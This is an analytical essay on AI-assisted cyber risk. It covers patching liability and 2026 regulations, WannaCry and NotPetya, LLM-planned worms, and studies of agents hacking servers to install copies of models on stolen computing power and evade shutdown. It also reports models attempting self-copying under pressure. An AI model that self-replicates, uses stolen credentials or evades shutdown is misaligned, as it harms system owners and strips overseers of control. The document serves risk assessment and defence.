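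A common view is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should pay for it. A maker can remove a shared default password from a million routers with a single change, so it makes little sense to leave that to a million owners. If the maker has released a patch and a company hasn't installed it for a year, the company is the better candidate to pay. Responsibility is harder to assign for an old router whose maker has ended support. The maker could argue that nobody can support a product forever, and the owner could argue that the router still works. If makers had to promise a minimum period of updates, both would at least know in advance when the owner's responsibility begins.

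Charging open-source maintainers would be harder to justify. Many are volunteers, and some would quit if they became liable for software they give away. The companies that earn money from the software could pay instead, as could the AI companies whose models add to the maintainers' work. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026).

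### Government rules in late 2026

The US directives apply to the organisations that run systems, while the main European laws apply to the makers of products.

| Measure | Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on security updates | Federal civilian agencies | Fix flaws in order of risk, the most urgent within three days | Deadlines apply from 7 December 2026 |
| FedRAMP rules | Cloud services certified for US government use | Find and fix flaws in line with the directive | 7 December 2026, with a grace period to 7 March 2027 |
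| US directive on unsupported devices | Federal civilian agencies | Replace unsupported equipment at the edge of the network | February 2026, with removals due from early 2027 |
| UK product security law | Makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet | No shared default passwords, and a stated period of updates | April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024 | Makers of software and connected devices | Report exploited flaws quickly, and later provide free security updates, normally for at least five years | Reporting from September 2026, other main duties from December 2027 |
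| EU Product Liability Directive, as adopted in 2024 | Makers, including software makers | Compensate people harmed by a defective product, which can include one without needed security updates | Products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 |

The US deadlines are the strictest but cover the fewest systems. CISA encourages private companies to follow them but can't require it. Inside Privacy notes that the deadlines bind government contractors only through their contracts. A deadline also helps little before a patch or workaround exists, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

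Enforcement varies too. According to SecurityWeek, the previous US rules didn't penalise agencies that missed their deadlines. By contrast, FedRAMP will withdraw certification from cloud services that don't follow the new rules after the grace period, so those providers could lose government customers.

The Product Liability Directive comes closest to making the responsible party pay, but it compensates only individuals, so a company that loses business after an attack through someone else's router can't claim under it. None of the six measures requires an ordinary private firm to install a patch by a set date.

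The US directives raise the model's removal rate inside government networks, while the European laws mostly reduce the inflow by making new products safer. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to provide updates generally doesn't cover products that went on sale before December 2027, so many routers and cameras already in use could stay unpatched until their owners throw them away.

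## Whether many small breaches can add up to a catastrophe

The argument's sixth premise is that intrusions through old weaknesses can cause very large harm. Cheap agents make many more small organisations worth attacking, but whether that could cause a catastrophe depends mostly on whether the losses happen separately or all at once.

### What would count as a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, quotes a participant who referred to economic harm of $20 billion a year as the "catastrophic" level and thought that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed it. That may be true, but a yearly total can consist of a million separate losses that banks, insurers and police deal with one at a time. A catastrophe here means a single event, or a closely linked series, that does harm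 faster than people can repair it. Examples are weeks without power across a region, many deaths, or tens of billions of dollars in losses within days.

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a breach that costs $1 million. If the breaches are independent, about 100 firms are breached each year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total loss is between about $80 million and $120 million. Now suppose that all the firms use one product, which has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker into all of them. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but it comes from a $10 billion loss about once a century, with no losses in most years.

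Losses can also do more harm when they happen at the same time than when they are spread out. If one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can go to the next one, but if every hospital in the region loses them on the same day, the ambulances have nowhere to go and the hospitals compete for the same few recovery specialists.

More independent breaches mostly increase total yearly losses. They would add up to a catastrophe only if something linked them, such as shared software or a single attacker who controls all the victims' systems. An attacker with agents could break into thousands of organisations through different weaknesses, wait, and damage them all together. A criminal who wants money has little reason to wait, but a hostile state might. The attacker would lose access to some victims while waiting, however. If owners each day close 1% of the attacker's remaining ways in, only about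 37% are left after 100 days.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 caused linked losses like these without any AI. WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya looked similar, but its victims couldn't recover their files by paying. Both spread through the same Windows flaw, which Microsoft had patched on 14 March.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
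| Age of the patch | 59 days | 105 days |
| Means of spreading | The Windows flaw | A tampered update of Ukrainian accounting software, then the Windows flaw and stolen credentials |
| Scale | Hundreds of thousands of computers within days | Whole company networks, many of them belonging to firms with offices in Ukraine |
| Estimated cost | Often put at about $4 billion | Over $10 billion |
| What stopped it | A web address that switched it off | It ran out of machines it could reach |

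Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) cite the scale of WannaCry and the cost of NotPetya in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. WannaCry soon stopped spreading because of a quirk in its code. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address on the first day. NotPetya had no such check, but its reach was limited because it looked for machines only on networks it had already entered, not on the wider internet.

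NotPetya also collected credentials from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. One unpatched machine could therefore bring down patched ones if an administrator had logged in to it. Guan and colleagues write that patching the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt it, but NotPetya is at least a partial exception.

These attacks are the best evidence for the sixth premise. A known flaw and reused credentials were enough to cause around $10 billion in damage. The evidence that such attacks cause deaths is much weaker. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Ghafur and colleagues (2019), cited by Guan and colleagues, found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% but found no difference in mortality.

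Luck helped the shipping company Maersk recover from the NotPetya malware. NotPetya wiped the servers that managed Maersk's user accounts, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. This accidental isolation preserved the copy that Maersk used to rebuild its network.

### Software that thousands of organisations share

One route to a catastrophe repeats the pattern of 2017, with agents doing the work inside each network. It has four premises.

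1. Thousands of organisations run the same product or take updates from the same source.
2. An attacker can get into many of them before they patch, or can tamper with an update.
3. Agents can then do serious damage in most of those networks at about the same time.
4. The victims can't recover quickly.

The PaperCut campaign supports the claim about speed, since its agents entered hundreds of organisations within days. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a group called TeamPCP that compromised packages in three of the main collections that programmers download code from. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) adds that the group's malware stole tokens and used them to publish tampered packages with valid signatures. Such packages can pass the automatic checks that AI coding agents rely on. A single stolen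 token can therefore endanger everyone who installs a package published with it.

The main objection is that systems differ, so the same entry point may lead to an isolated print server in one company and to the administrator's account in another. Among PaperCut's customers, the agents are known to have gained full control in only about 3% of the organisations they entered.

An agent could adapt to these differences where an ordinary worm would fail. Guan and colleagues tested this with a worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and smart devices. In seven days it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read public advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

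So there is evidence for the reply, but it comes from a network that the researchers had filled with common weaknesses. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The worm spread slowly, growing from one machine to about 21 in a week, which means it doubled about every 38 hours. At that pace, it would take about a month to reach 300,000 machines, whereas WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands within days. The worm might spread faster on a network with more machines, or much more slowly where most machines were secure.

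Because such a worm can switch methods, no single patch would stop it, and defenders would need measures that work against many methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that dividing networks into separate parts, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching still block its spread.

Recovery depends heavily on backups. An intruder with administrator access can delete backups connected to the network, and an agent might find them sooner than a person would, but no agent can delete a copy on a disconnected disk. So the claim that victims couldn't recover is plausible for organisations with poor backups but weak for the rest. Nobody has measured how many organisations fall into each group.

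### Essential services with old equipment

Damage to power, water or hospitals could be catastrophic even if the attacker reached only a few organisations. Such a catastrophe depends on four conditions: essential services use equipment nobody can patch, intruders can reach it, they can use it to do lasting damage, and staff can't keep the service running without it.

Good evidence shows that old equipment is still in use, such as the unsupported routers that Verizon found at energy and utility companies. But some old controls have no network connection, which can protect a plant.

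The usual objection is that attacking industrial controls takes specialist knowledge. Two plants may use the same controller for different jobs, so an intruder who can switch off a pump may not know whether doing so matters. Plants also have mechanical safety devices that don't respond to computer commands.

AI models have started to weaken this objection. Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, one of the AISI ranges, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. This is evidence that an agent can sometimes do the specialist work, though only in a simulation. An attacker may also not need to reach the control systems to cause serious disruption. WannaCry disrupted hospitals by disabling ordinary Windows computers, and a power company that can't use its office network may have trouble sending out repair crews.

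Both replies concern disruption. To keep the power off for weeks, an attacker would probably have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or hit many operators at once and stop them from working by hand. None of the AI-assisted campaigns of 2025 and 2026 is known to have done either. The step from access to lasting physical damage therefore has the least evidence of any part of this route.

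### Agents that run on stolen computing power

An agent needs powerful computers to run its model, and normally somebody pays for them and can switch them off. METR introduced the term "rogue replication" in 2024 for agents that acquire their own resources and evade attempts to shut them down, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise it. AISI divided the ability into four parts, which can serve as the premises of this route:

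- The agent obtains a copy of its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- It obtains money or computing power.
- It installs the model on new machines.
- It keeps running there for a long time.

Open-weight models largely satisfy the first condition, but an agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights from its developer.

Leaked credentials can provide the computing power that AI agents need. Google's September 2026 report describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account. Mitchell reports that the intruder switched on AI services, set up machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. According to Lojo, this happened in April and the intruder also installed software for running agents. The case is strong evidence that one leaked token can be enough to run agents at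 a victim's expense. Because a person appears to have organised the intrusion, it is only weak evidence that agents could do the same for themselves.

The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes attackers who use stolen credentials to run AI at other people's expense. Charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some organisations lost as much as $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware for a small open-weight model can be rented for $1 to $2 an hour. At those prices, $100,000 would run between 2,000 and 4,000 copies for a day, if the cloud company let one customer use that many processors. The April intruder presumably asked for more because of such limits.

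The most direct test of whether agents can install copies on new machines is by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. They told agents to break into a server, take its login details and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both installed an open-weight model called Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. In another experiment, the smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction.

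These servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw, stored its own login details where the agent could find them, and had no defences. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues also told the agents which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors.

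A simple calculation shows how much that obstacle matters. A population of agents grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy tries one machine an hour,

new copies per copy = hours it survives × share of machines that are suitable × chance of success on a suitable one

The table uses the 33% success rate and compares a copy that lasts ten days with one that lasts 12 hours. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder. The shares of suitable machines are invented.

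| Machines tried that are suitable | New copies if each lasts 10 days | New copies if each lasts 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All, as in the test | 79 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

Wherever the figure is below 1, the population dies out. This gives some support to the objection that owners will close stolen accounts. Air and colleagues argue that stopping such an agent means disabling every copy, but defenders can also stop it from growing by finding copies sooner. A sudden bill of $100,000 a day should help them notice. But a loss of $1 million takes ten days at that rate, so some victims may have been slow to react.

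The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly avoids the shortage of suitable machines. It installs its model only on machines with a graphics processor, and its copies on weaker devices send their queries to those machines. The researchers conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and that AI companies' safeguards can't stop the worm because it doesn't use their services. Both conclusions hold in the laboratory, but nobody has reported testing whether the worm could survive for months among owners who are looking for it.

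It is also unclear whether agents would try to spread without being told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, but they also cite a test by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. Even if agents don't spread unprompted, that offers little protection against a person who builds a worm on purpose.

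*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that some systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. Thousands of agents that only steal computing power would be an expensive nuisance rather than a catastrophe. They would become much more dangerous if they could also damage essential services, or if they all acted on the same harmful goal at once.

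### How experts rate the risk

Expert assessments support concern about large-scale harm but don't estimate its probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that nobody had reported AI systems carrying out whole cyberattacks in the real world, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. The report's explanation was that models lose track during long attacks and fail to recover from simple errors. This is less reassuring now that models have completed AISI's long test attacks and agents have done most of the work in real ones.

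The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious about the balance between attack and defence, which it says AI could shift unpredictably. It also reproduces a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries about readiness for attacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures how prepared people feel, which may be quite different from how well a water company would cope with an attack.

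AISI reported in 2025 that the five models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could complete many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues quote a later AISI measure, in which success at such tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's more recent network tests are evidence of greater skill, but they use small networks and can't be used to estimate national losses.

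The newest broad assessment is *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts that studied the Hugging Face incident. It warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

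Other experts put more weight on the limited harm so far. One expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered self-replication probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen credentials and ordinary software flaws. The record fits that ranking, since the damage at Hugging Face was small and most known AI-assisted campaigns have led to theft. But a short record is weak evidence about rare events. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance each year, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. We would also see none if the danger didn't exist, so this calculation doesn't show that it does.

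AI companies have also given self-replication less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release, and that in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection. Both companies made these changes while their models were getting better at self-replication.
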